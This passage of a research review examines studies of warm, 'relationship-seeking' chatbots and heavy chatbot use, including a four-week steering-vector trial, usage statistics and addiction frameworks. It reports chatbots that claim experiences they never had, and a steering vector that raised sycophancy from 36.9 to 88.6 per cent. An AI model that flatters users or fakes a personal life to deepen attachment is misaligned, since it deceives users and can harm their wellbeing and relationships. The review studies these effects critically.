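Cheng and colleagues tested only two levels of flattery, in a single session. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's warmth instead of its approval in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used five levels and followed people for four weeks, long enough to look for a gap between wanting and liking.

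A chatbot at the warm end of the trial's scale, labelled "relationship-seeking", jokes, expresses simulated emotion, claims experiences it has never had, and tells the user more about itself as the conversations go on. A chatbot at the cold end is formal and distant.

### How a steering vector works

The team used Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model that Meta lets anyone download and alter. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations to push the model toward a particular behaviour.

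To make theirs, Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of examples, each with a warm reply and a cold one. They then adjusted the numbers in the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. The model itself stayed the same. During the trial, the software changed the activations at layer 31 as the model worked on each reply:

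new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how strongly the vector changes the model's activations. If one activation is 2.0 and the matching number in the vector is 0.4, the result is 2.4 when λ is +1, 1.8 when it is −0.5, and 2.0 when it is 0. The same addition changes thousands of activations at once, and the later layers turn them into a warmer or colder reply.

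Developers can also instruct a model to be friendly, but users can override that instruction. When simulated users asked for a less friendly style, models instructed to be warm dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point warmth scale, while a strongly steered Llama model changed by less than 0.25 points.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering works on average, but that its effect varies from one input to the next and is unreliable for many behaviours. Kirk and colleagues therefore tested their vector on 297 people before the trial. As λ increased from −1 to +1, these people rated the chatbot as steadily warmer, and its replies stayed about as coherent.

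### Who took part and what they did

The main trial began with 2,028 adults, chosen through the paid-research website Prolific to match the British population in age, sex and ethnicity. A third had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and 4 per cent of all participants did so every day. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1) for the whole trial.

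They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters, such as health and relationships, or British policy. Some chatbots had summaries of the person's earlier conversations and others had no memory. Participants talked to their chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, rated it after each conversation, and answered questions about attachment every Friday.

A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session, and those who returned about a month later answered more questions. The researchers didn't assign people at random to the long or the short study, so comparisons between the two are weaker than comparisons within either.

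The table gives the difference between the two warm settings and the two cold ones in the main trial, in points on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
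| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Memory made no clear difference to how much people liked the chatbot. This is some evidence against Mishra's argument that chatbots are especially powerful because they adapt to the user, but people used the chatbot for only five or ten minutes a day, so it had little to remember.

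### A peak at moderate warmth

The averages in the table don't show how differently people responded to the two warm settings. People found the chatbot most engaging and likeable at +0.5, and less so at +1. Attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship also peaked at +0.5.

This curve resembles the one that peak shift produces, which also falls again beyond its highest point, but many ordinary preferences have the same shape. People prefer a warm bath to a cold or scalding one, and a warm bath isn't a supernormal stimulus. The chatbot would be supernormal if people's preference peaked beyond the range of normal human warmth, but the trial had no human partner to show where that range lies. People's favourite chatbot was warmer than a good friend if such a friend typically writes at about +0.2 on this scale, but cooler if the friend writes at +0.7.

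Researchers could narrow this down fairly easily by grading messages between friends on the same warmth scale, but they would still need to compare how strongly people respond to the friend and to the chatbot. De Freitas's prediction that companions will draw out attachment and caregiving with "unusual force" needs the same comparison. Warmth did increase attachment, but without a friend or even a pet for comparison, we can't tell whether an extra six points of sadness is unusual.

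The peak's position is also approximate. Because the settings were only 0, +0.5 and +1, the true peak could be some way to either side of +0.5. Kirk and colleagues suggest that extreme warmth puts people off much as a nearly human robot face does, because people tend not to believe a machine that claims to have lived a life. If so, the peak may depend on the model, since a more capable chatbot might be convincing at a level of warmth that sounded false from Llama.

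### Warmth and agreement

The steering vector made the model more agreeable as well as warmer, although a warm chatbot doesn't have to agree with its user. Such a chatbot could say, kindly and with a joke, that skipping a sister's wedding is a terrible idea. The model's score on a test of sycophancy rose from 36.9 per cent with the vector set at −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at +1.5, a somewhat wider range than the trial used. People may therefore have responded to the agreement, the humour, the self-disclosure or some mixture of these, and the trial can't separate them. No one has yet varied these ingredients of warmth separately, the way Ross-Smith could add white stripes to a model gull's head without changing the shape of its bill.

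In the policy conversations, the researchers told the chatbot to argue for each proposal whatever the participant thought. Over the whole month, people found these conversations about as engaging as the personal ones and rated the chatbot 4.3 points more helpful. This is rough evidence that a chatbot doesn't have to take users' side to hold their interest, at least in short sessions that they are paid to attend. But the topics differed in many other ways, and some participants will have supported the proposals anyway.

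Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied agreement more directly in five experiments with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks and used a sample that matched the American population. They found that a chatbot that often affirmed users' views changed how users approached the people closest to them. This doesn't settle whether agreement also makes people want to return to the chatbot, a question that a trial of warmth leaves open.

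### How warm ordinary chatbots are

Kirk and colleagues compared their settings with real products by giving 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 graded the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year, and the median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28.

That would put a typical 2025 chatbot between the default Llama and the setting people liked best, so its developer could still have gained approval by making it a little warmer. But developers might overestimate how much users want warmth, because they often train models on people's judgements of short exchanges. In the trial's first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points.

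This kind of training may not have caused the upward trend, since companies may have made their models friendlier on purpose. A single reply to a test prompt is also limited evidence of how a chatbot behaves over weeks, and the data do not include the models people use now.

### Liking over four weeks

The gap in engagement ratings between the warm and cold chatbots narrowed from 11 points to 4 on a 100-point scale. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3.2 points over the 19 sessions after the first. Ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 points a session, or about 3.6 points. People did habituate to warmth, but only slightly, and after a month they still found the warm chatbots more engaging.

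The effect of warmth on helpfulness ratings did not change in this way. The novelty of a friendly manner seems to have worn off, while people judged the chatbot's usefulness by other things. Similarly, personal conversations began 2.6 points more engaging than policy debates but lost that advantage over the month.

*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, a smaller study from 2026, found less sign of fading. Over six weeks, it compared versions of a chatbot that coached people to walk more, one of them empathetic. Participants tended to trust the empathetic version more, and ratings of the chatbots sometimes improved modestly with time. However, 18 participants did not complete all six weeks, and those who stay in such a study are likely to be the ones who enjoy it. Kirk's trial lost few people, in about equal numbers at each setting, so its downward trend is more reliable.

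### Sadness when the conversations end

Liking for the warm chatbots declined, but attachment grew in one sense. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations with the AI were over, which Kirk and colleagues use as their measure of separation distress. This rating rose by about 1.9 points a week across all the settings, and by a further 0.6 points a week for each one-unit increase in λ.

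The general rise from the first Friday to the fourth was nearly 6 points, and the gap between the warmest and coldest settings widened by another 3.7 (0.61 × 2 × 3). Most of the increase therefore happened regardless of the chatbot's warmth. The final week, when people were about to lose daily access, drove this increase. Some of the sadness may have been about the end of a paid routine, since 93 per cent of participants said they had enjoyed the study. This can't easily explain the extra rise among people with warm chatbots, who lost the same routine and pay, but the evidence for that extra rise only just passed the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.045).

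Attachment also often grows as excitement fades in good marriages and friendships. The researchers acknowledge this but note that people in a healthy relationship usually come to feel better understood. In the trial, participants' sense of connection and understanding fell by 1.7 points a week, and it fell faster with warmer chatbots.

Kirk and colleagues treat separation distress as a sign of wanting. But someone may be sad on the last day of an evening class without feeling any urge to sign up for another. The question about seeking AI companionship in future is closer to wanting in Berridge and Robinson's sense. People who had talked to warm chatbots for a month scored 5.8 points higher on it, after the researchers adjusted for their initial answers. In the short study, a single conversation with a warm chatbot made no detectable difference a month later.

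This is good evidence that repeated contact with a warm chatbot can make people want more of it. It is weaker evidence that wanting diverged from liking, because people still found the warm chatbots more engaging at the end, so it is unsurprising that they wanted more of them. The researchers also measured this intention only at the beginning and end of the month, so they couldn't see whether it kept rising as the ratings fell.

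### The choice to say goodbye

Since people don't always report their feelings accurately, the researchers also gave participants a choice. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers were about to shut down and offered them a last conversation to say goodbye. Participants were paid the same either way, so staying took up their time without earning them more.

Forty-four per cent stayed, and their separation distress scores averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left at once. This difference suggests that the questionnaire measured something real. Only 28 per cent stayed after a single session, so politeness alone probably doesn't explain why people stayed.

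The rate was highest at moderate warmth, but it was also raised at the coldest setting, and on average it was not clearly higher for warm chatbots than for cold ones. Kirk and colleagues think some people were curious how such a stiff chatbot would respond to a goodbye. About 16 per cent of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent at the other settings.

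Staying for a farewell chat is also an odd measure of compulsive use, because someone can do so out of fondness for the chatbot and then leave without difficulty.

### Wanting more while liking less

The trends above are averages, which could hide people who went in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues estimated each participant's trends in liking and separation distress and sorted people into four profiles. In the first version of the paper, the share of participants in each profile was as follows.

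| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress rose | 44.8% | 23.4% |
| Separation distress fell | 12.7% | 19.1% |

In the revised version, the top right-hand group, whose distress rose while their liking fell, makes up 23.0 per cent. The researchers call this profile "decoupled dependency".

The figure of nearly a quarter of the public reflects only the direction of people's changes, not their size. It fully includes a person whose liking fell by half a point and whose sadness rose by half a point. Dolan, citing Impram and Szabo's review, reports that involvement with chatbots spans a wide spectrum, and four groups are a crude way to divide it. The method also pulls each person's estimated trend toward the average, which for sadness was upward.

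The table gives another reason for caution. Distress rose in 68.2 per cent of people and liking fell in 42.5 per cent. If the two were independent, both would occur in about 29 per cent of people (0.682 × 0.425). The actual figure is lower, so wanting (as measured by distress) and liking tended to move together.

Whether warmth makes the profile more common is a better question, because the researchers assigned warmth at random. They report the effect as a number needed to harm, which is how many people have to be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected. The number is 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones, which is an increase of 4.3 percentage points (1 divided by 23). If the overall share of 23 per cent lies about midway between the two groups, roughly 21 per cent of people with cold chatbots and 25 per cent of those with warm ones showed the profile. Most of the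 people who showed it with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one too.

The first version of the paper reported a number needed to harm of 20, a difference of 5 percentage points. It also compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot, which is closest to how people use companion apps, with people who debated policy with a cold one. For that comparison, the number was 12, or 8.3 percentage points. "Harm" is only the name of the statistic. For all these figures, the researchers counted a pattern in questionnaire answers, which does not show that anyone's life got worse.

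### No measurable effect on wellbeing

The researchers found very little direct evidence of harm or benefit. They measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the month, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Compared with cold chatbots, warm ones changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations and social health by +0.05, and neither result was distinguishable from zero. The margins of error are narrow enough to rule out an average effect much bigger than a tenth of a standard deviation, but not serious harm to a few people, which would barely move an average across two thousand.

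Warmth did lift people's mood just after a conversation, by 2.9 points more than coldness did, but this benefit shrank over the month.

The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters finished with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations lower than people who debated policy. To see whether the personal conversations were harmful, the researchers compared both groups with people from the short study, who had a single session. The personal group was no worse off than the single-session group, while the policy group was 0.16 standard deviations better off. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people who had personal conversations may have missed an opportunity to feel better. But it is unclear why debating policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health. Because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, the comparison may partly reflect who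 signed up for a month of daily tasks.

These results don't meet the fourth check for a supernormal stimulus, that the response causes harm, at least for the average adult over a month. They also give little support to the coping account, since someone who copes well by talking to a warm chatbot should feel better after a month of it. But most participants had been recruited for a study and were not seeking comfort.

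### What a fixed ten minutes a day leaves out

The summary of Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, which presents research from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The paper is more careful, noting that drug dependence usually increases with the dose, whereas the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. It also treats displacement, in which heavy use takes time away from sleep or friends, as a likelier source of harm than the conversations themselves.

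That comparison with drugs is looser than it seems, because λ sets how warm the chatbot is, not how much people use it. A chatbot could be too warm for most people and still be one that some of them use compulsively. The trial held the amount of use constant. Participants could miss one session a week, but otherwise the schedule and the pay determined when they came back. They could not stay up late using the chatbot and had no reason to set themselves a limit. The trial therefore could not have shown escalating use or failed attempts to cut down, so their absence is not evidence against the addiction view.

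A follow-up could keep the five settings and drop the schedule. After the fourth week, researchers could leave each chatbot available for another month without paying participants, ask them how much they planned to use it, and record how much they did. If warmth creates a compulsion, people with chatbots at +0.5 should exceed their planned use more often than people with cold chatbots. Kirk and colleagues say it is unclear whether the cold chatbots that participants grew to like would keep real users, who aren't paid to return.

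### Who responded most

People with poorer social health before the trial (more loneliness and less contact with others) found the chatbots less engaging than other participants did, but were keener to seek AI companionship afterwards. This could be wanting without liking, but it also fits the coping account, because lonely people may turn to a companion they don't much enjoy when they have few better options.

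Earlier habits and attitudes predicted larger differences. People who already used AI heavily scored 11 points higher on separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, and 20 points higher on the intention to seek AI companionship. Those who had already liked the idea of a friendly AI showed the largest differences. As in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, how people responded to an AI was closely related to what they had wanted from it beforehand.

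The researchers ran 104 tests of whether any of these groups was especially sensitive to a warm chatbot on personal topics, and none showed a clear effect after correction for the number of tests. Lonely and enthusiastic people responded more strongly to chatbots in general, including cold ones that argued about the health service. If loneliness makes people vulnerable to simulated affection in particular, the effect was too small for a trial of two thousand people to detect, or takes longer than a month to develop.

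## How much people use chatbots and what heavy use goes with

Kirk and colleagues set how long their participants talked to a chatbot each day. Outside a trial, people choose how long they talk, and most of their requests to general-purpose assistants are practical.

### What people ask assistants for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic. Practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80 per cent. The topics closest to companionship were relationships and personal reflection, at 1.9 per cent of messages, and games and role play, at 0.4 per cent, according to a United Nations University summary of the study.

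Use has since spread further into private life. According to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), 49 per cent of American adults now use chatbots, up from 33 per cent two years earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports figures OpenAI released in October 2026, based on a million messages a month. The share of work-related messages fell from 51.6 per cent in July 2024 to 32.2 per cent in September 2026. Practical guidance, including tutoring and questions about health and fitness, was the largest category at 28.1 per cent.

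Estimates of how much chatbot use is emotional vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that an American panel shared between July 2025 and June 2026. About 22 per cent concerned health, broadly defined, and a fifth of those were about emotional support. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report on a document that an OpenAI employee gave the newspaper. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with the study by Chatterji and colleagues, analyses 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

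| What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Conversations about emotional support | about 4% | Rutgers University |
| Chats asking for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems | about 15% | OpenAI document, in Faisal |
| Conversations that attach a personal disclosure to a concrete request | a fifth or more | *How People Use ChatGPT* |

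Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that she feels awful about a quarrel and asks it to draft an apology to her sister. The four-country study would probably count this as expressive. OpenAI would probably count it as writing, a category that includes personal communication. It would not count as "expressing", because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) reserves that label for messages that contain no request. OpenAI also leaves out users who don't allow it to train on their data, and people who have intimate conversations may be more likely to refuse.

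Far more people use chatbots for emotional support than its share of messages suggests. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that, in one study, nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Almost half of users in severe psychological distress had done so. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social engagement with AI.

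These figures are compatible with the 1.9 per cent. If 100 users send 100 messages each, and 30 of them each write 6 messages about their feelings while the rest write none, then 180 of the 10,000 messages, or 1.8 per cent, are about feelings. Most people who confide in an assistant may do so only occasionally.

### Heavy users and emotional users

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) searched more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues to find people who confide in ChatGPT more often. They wrote 25 questions about the conversations, such as whether the user sought support or the chatbot used a pet name, and had a language model answer them.

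The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak to ChatGPT aloud. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and added any new ones to a group of heavy users, whom they kept following. About 6,000 people in the group spoke mainly English. Most of these English speakers triggered most kinds of cue in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations, if at all. Cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations.

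So even among the heaviest voice users, most were not having emotional conversations. Text users probably have even fewer, since most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. This supports the sceptics' point that you can tell little about what a person uses a chatbot for from how many hours they spend on it. But the cues are an imperfect guide to validation, because a chatbot can praise someone's business plan for an hour without expressing any affection.

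Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 voice users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to feel distress when its voice or personality changed, though only a minority of either group considered it a friend. The survey appeared as a pop-up that people could ignore, so those with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more likely to answer.

To look for escalation, the researchers then fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations containing a given cue, for each heavy user with at least 14 days of activity. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, and a few rose. Some of the decline may be an artefact, because people entered the group on an exceptionally busy day and may have been going through an unusual time. The lines also track what conversations contained, not how long they were, so they can't show whether people's use was increasing.

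OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. Over the same period, they doubled the number of different kinds of task they had tried. For the average user, this is a simpler explanation for the increase than tolerance. But a few people could still be sending many more messages of the same kind without it showing in the average.

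### Time and topics on a companion app

Emotional conversation is common on Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the platform, 237 of whom donated their chat histories. Users sought emotional or social support in 80.3 per cent of the donated sessions and took part in romantic or intimate role play in 68.0 per cent. They sometimes sought support while playing a character in a story.

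Only 11.8 per cent gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51.0 per cent used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbots. A survey in which people pick one main purpose will therefore miss many who have formed some kind of bond.

The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* gives these users' self-reported average daily use over the past week, on a six-step scale from under 10 minutes to more than 3 hours. The mean was 2.75, between the steps for 10–30 minutes and 31–60 minutes. The standard deviation was 1.52, so a person one standard deviation above the mean reported roughly one to two hours a day.

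These people were regular users who had been on the app for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. Even so, by their own estimates, the typical user spent less than an hour a day on it.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied the effects of chatbots experimentally in the 28-day trial that also recorded a shift in people's preferences towards AI. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day but could continue for as long as they liked.

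The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three modes and one of three kinds of conversation, which makes nine groups of about 109 people:

| | Personal topics | Non-personal topics | No set topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Neutral voice | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Engaging voice | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The neutral voice was professional and emotionally distant, and the engaging one was livelier than ChatGPT's default. A personal prompt might be a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory, and a non-personal one might be a question about how to budget. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

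The latest version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effect of the assigned mode or conversation type on any of the four outcomes. Kirk and colleagues studied about twice as many people and also found no effect of a warmer chatbot on wellbeing.

In an earlier account of the trial, however, Phang and colleagues reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, but only after adjusting for how long people had used the chatbot. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, and adjusting for something people do afterwards can undo that. Suppose voice mode is pleasant enough that contented people chat for an hour, while only unhappy people chat that long by text. Comparing people who chatted for an hour in each mode would then make voice look beneficial,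 even if it has no effect on loneliness or dependence.

The researchers could have missed a small effect. Each mode had about 327 people. With two groups of that size, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for people's initial answers. Dropout adds to the uncertainty, since only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished. The researchers also took their starting measures of dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any changes in the first few days.

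### Why longer use went with worse outcomes

The assigned conditions made no detectable difference to outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whatever their condition. Most participants used it for little more than the required 140 minutes over the month, but a few used it for far longer. Participants in the top tenths by time used became more dependent on the chatbot, reported more problematic use and had less contact with other people.

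Nobody assigned people to long or short use, so this correlation is not an experimental result, although press reports often treat it as one. Reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is the cause, could produce the same correlation. For example, ten of 100 participants might go through a break-up in the second week. Their loneliness rises from 2.0 to 2.6 on the trial's four-point scale, and they start talking to ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day instead of five. The other 90 stay at 2.0 and five minutes. The heaviest tenth of users would then end the month 0.6 points lonelier than the rest, even though the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not help, because the break-ups came later.

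The randomised part of the trial offers an indirect check on whether long use makes people lonelier. The most common condition among the top tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic, which hints that this combination encourages long use. If it does, and long use makes people lonelier, people assigned to it should have ended up lonelier on average. The trial detected no such difference, but the average would barely have changed if only a few people in each group were drawn into long use.

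On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month and socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether either change would have happened without it.

### Which came first over a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in Psychological Science, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Following people over time can at least show whether changes in their chatbot use come before changes in their loneliness, or the other way round.

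Whether chatbot use predicted loneliness depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but more chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

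Together the two results suggest a vicious circle in which lonely people turn to chatbots and become lonelier, but the evidence for each half comes from a different measure. A single question picks up passing moods, so it is noisier but can detect changes that a stable scale would miss. Scores on a stable scale change little, which leaves little change for chatbot use to predict. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance and advise against strong conclusions.

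The result for social connection supports the compensatory account, but the other result counts against the version in which the chatbot relieves loneliness. Neither proves cause and effect, because an event in someone's life can affect both chatbot use and loneliness, one sooner than the other. A man who moves to a new city may download a companion app in the first week but not feel really isolated until the third month. His chatbot use would predict his later loneliness without causing it.

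### Character.AI users at a single point in time

Zhang and colleagues found that more intensive users of Character.AI had higher well-being, while people who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being. The link between companionship use and lower well-being was stronger among people who used the app intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. If heavy use were harmful in itself, intensive users in general should have had lower well-being.

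The intensity scale partly explains why it wasn't. Only one of its seven items is about time. Others cover whether respondents are proud to tell people that they use chatbots, and how many chatbots they feel at ease discussing private matters with. Someone who is proud and at ease may well be more satisfied with life for reasons unrelated to the app.

The measure of well-being has a similar problem, since its six items include loneliness, social support and a sense of belonging. If people look for companionship on the app because they lack it elsewhere, they will score lower on well-being from the start. People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, as the compensatory account predicts. But network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in who used it this way. Single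 people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to use it mainly for companionship. Because the survey was taken only once, it cannot show whether people had small networks before they began using the app or only afterwards.

### The same app a year later

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 took part in the second. The team couldn't contact nearly 60 per cent of the original participants because they had stopped using Prolific, the website that recruited them.

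Losing people at random would only make the results less precise. Here, people who had used the app more intensively and people with higher well-being were both less likely to return. That kind of dropout can create a relationship out of nothing. In the invented example below, heavy and light users are equally happy at the start, but happy heavy users are especially likely to disappear:

| | At the start | A year later |
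|---|---|---|
| Heavy users, happy | 100 | 20 |
| Heavy users, unhappy | 100 | 40 |
| Light users, happy | 100 | 40 |
| Light users, unhappy | 100 | 50 |

Among those who return, 67 per cent of heavy users and 56 per cent of light users are unhappy, although nobody's happiness has changed. Zhang and colleagues used a standard correction, which uses each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning and then adjusts for it. Corrections of this kind can't account for events after the first survey, such as a new job that made someone happier and also left them no time for paid surveys.

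Use at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later, once the researchers had accounted for initial well-being and use at that later point. They did find a tiny indirect link. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and intensive use at that point went with lower well-being. A person one standard deviation higher on initial intensity was about 0.03 standard deviations lower on later well-being through this indirect link.

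The second step of that route compares use and well-being in the same survey, so, like any single survey, it can't show which affected the other. The same applies to the paper's main explanation, that chatbots displace human company. People who used the app more in the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with others only in that survey. Someone whose friends had moved away during the year, and who filled her evenings with Character.AI, would fit the pattern as well as someone who had dropped her friends for it.

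The study gives better evidence about how long use lasts. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 (about a quarter) had stopped using the app. The odds of still using it were 1.95 times as high for each additional standard deviation of initial intensity. If one user had a 75 per cent chance of continuing, a user one standard deviation higher would have about an 85 per cent chance. Using the app mainly for companionship made no clear difference to whether people continued, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the social bond makes the app hard to leave. The intensity scale has no item about trying to cut down, so the people who continued may include both contented users and some who wanted to stop and couldn't.

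## Tolerance, withdrawal and what happens when people stop

People who call heavy chatbot use an addiction often point to tolerance and withdrawal. ICD-11 requires neither for gaming disorder, but Griffiths's six-component model of addiction requires both, and much of the research on chatbot addiction relies on that model.

### Measuring tolerance

To show tolerance, researchers have to measure two things in the same person on at least two occasions: how much the person uses the chatbot, and how much a fixed amount of use does for them. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes a day in January, and those 20 minutes lift their mood by 3 points on a ten-point scale. By April, the figures might look like this:

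| | Minutes a day | Lift from the first 20 minutes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 1.5 points | Tolerance, if she stays longer to get the old lift back |
| Ben | 10 | 1.5 points | Habituation |
| Cleo | 40 | 3 points | She has found more uses for the chatbot |

Researchers would have to record both minutes and the lift to distinguish Ana from the other two, because she looks like Cleo on minutes alone and like Ben on the lift alone. Kirk and colleagues fixed the length of the sessions in their trial, so they could not have told Ana from Ben.

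### Five of the six components

Shen and colleagues looked for all of Griffiths's components in their 334 Reddit entries. They found symptoms in 197 entries, many of which mentioned more than one symptom.

| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 109 | 55.3% |
| Conflict | 63 | 32.0% |
| Difficulty managing emotions | 47 | 23.9% |
| Relapse | 45 | 22.8% |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 19.3% |
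| Mood modification | 28 | 14.2% |
| Changes in thinking, such as brain fog | 24 | 12.2% |

The table has no row for tolerance. Shen and colleagues write that they did not observe it in the traditional sense of needing more and more time to get the same effect. They still argue that the symptoms match Griffiths's model, although he requires all six components, including tolerance.

Salience, the most common symptom, was one of the weaker signs of trouble in Charlton and Danforth's survey of gamers. The entries about conflict and relapse are better evidence for the addiction view. One user kept trying to quit ChatGPT by deleting the account and failed each time, which is compulsive use whether or not the person needed to use it more and more.

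Tolerance might also be missing from the posts for reasons that have little to do with chatbots. Nobody asked these people about it, and few people track how long they spend chatting. Shen and colleagues add that parents or a poor internet connection can stop someone's use from rising. They suggest that people who develop tolerance to chatbots may instead open more conversations at once, use the chatbot for more kinds of task or turn to it for more kinds of support.

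OpenAI's figures show that ordinary users also branch out into new kinds of task, so a wider range of uses doesn't by itself show tolerance. If it did, Cleo would have developed tolerance, and so would anyone who learns a new use for a spreadsheet.

Shen and colleagues could make a better argument from a study of gamers that they cite. The gamers rarely said they needed more time, but they did chase new rewards to feel satisfied. Something similar could happen with the "AI Genie". When a role player's usual story stops being satisfying, the easiest remedy is to ask for a stranger or more intense one, which takes no longer to read. The "dose" would then become more intense without taking more time. Researchers could check chat histories for people who escalate their requests and enjoy the old ones less, since wanting variety alone would not show tolerance.

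### Tolerance under another name

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also used Griffiths's components, but on a much larger collection of 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions. A language model picked out 8,207 exchanges between a person and a companion and labelled any signs of addiction each appeared to show.

This version renames tolerance "attachment to chatbot". The researchers' instructions to the model still define it as needing more and more interaction to achieve the same effect. But their example is of someone who grew very attached to a chatbot "and talked to him every day", with no mention of needing longer conversations or getting less from them. A model that follows the example will count affection as tolerance, so the strong attachment found in 15 per cent of exchanges with romantic partners is weak evidence that users needed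 more and more interaction.

The labels for other signs are just as broad. One user sent a companion a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and too distracted to work. Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs of addiction, mood modification and salience, but most people in a new relationship would show both. The model's labels matched human judgements with 80 per cent accuracy. However, the judges also worked from the researchers' definitions and examples, so their agreement can't show that the labels measure addiction.

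Disruption to daily life was more common in exchanges with companions that acted as coaches (25 per cent) or guardians (19 per cent) than with those that acted as romantic partners. This is some evidence against the supernormal view, because if exaggerated affection caused the disruption, it should have been most common with romantic partners. But these figures come only from what people chose to post, and people whose lives are already disrupted have more reason to want a coach.

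### How questionnaires ask about it

A questionnaire can go wrong in the same way. Ana and Cleo could both agree with "I use chatbots more and more". To pick out Ana, the item would have to be something like "I need to chat for longer than I used to in order to feel as good", and even then her answer would depend on her memory of how she felt in January.

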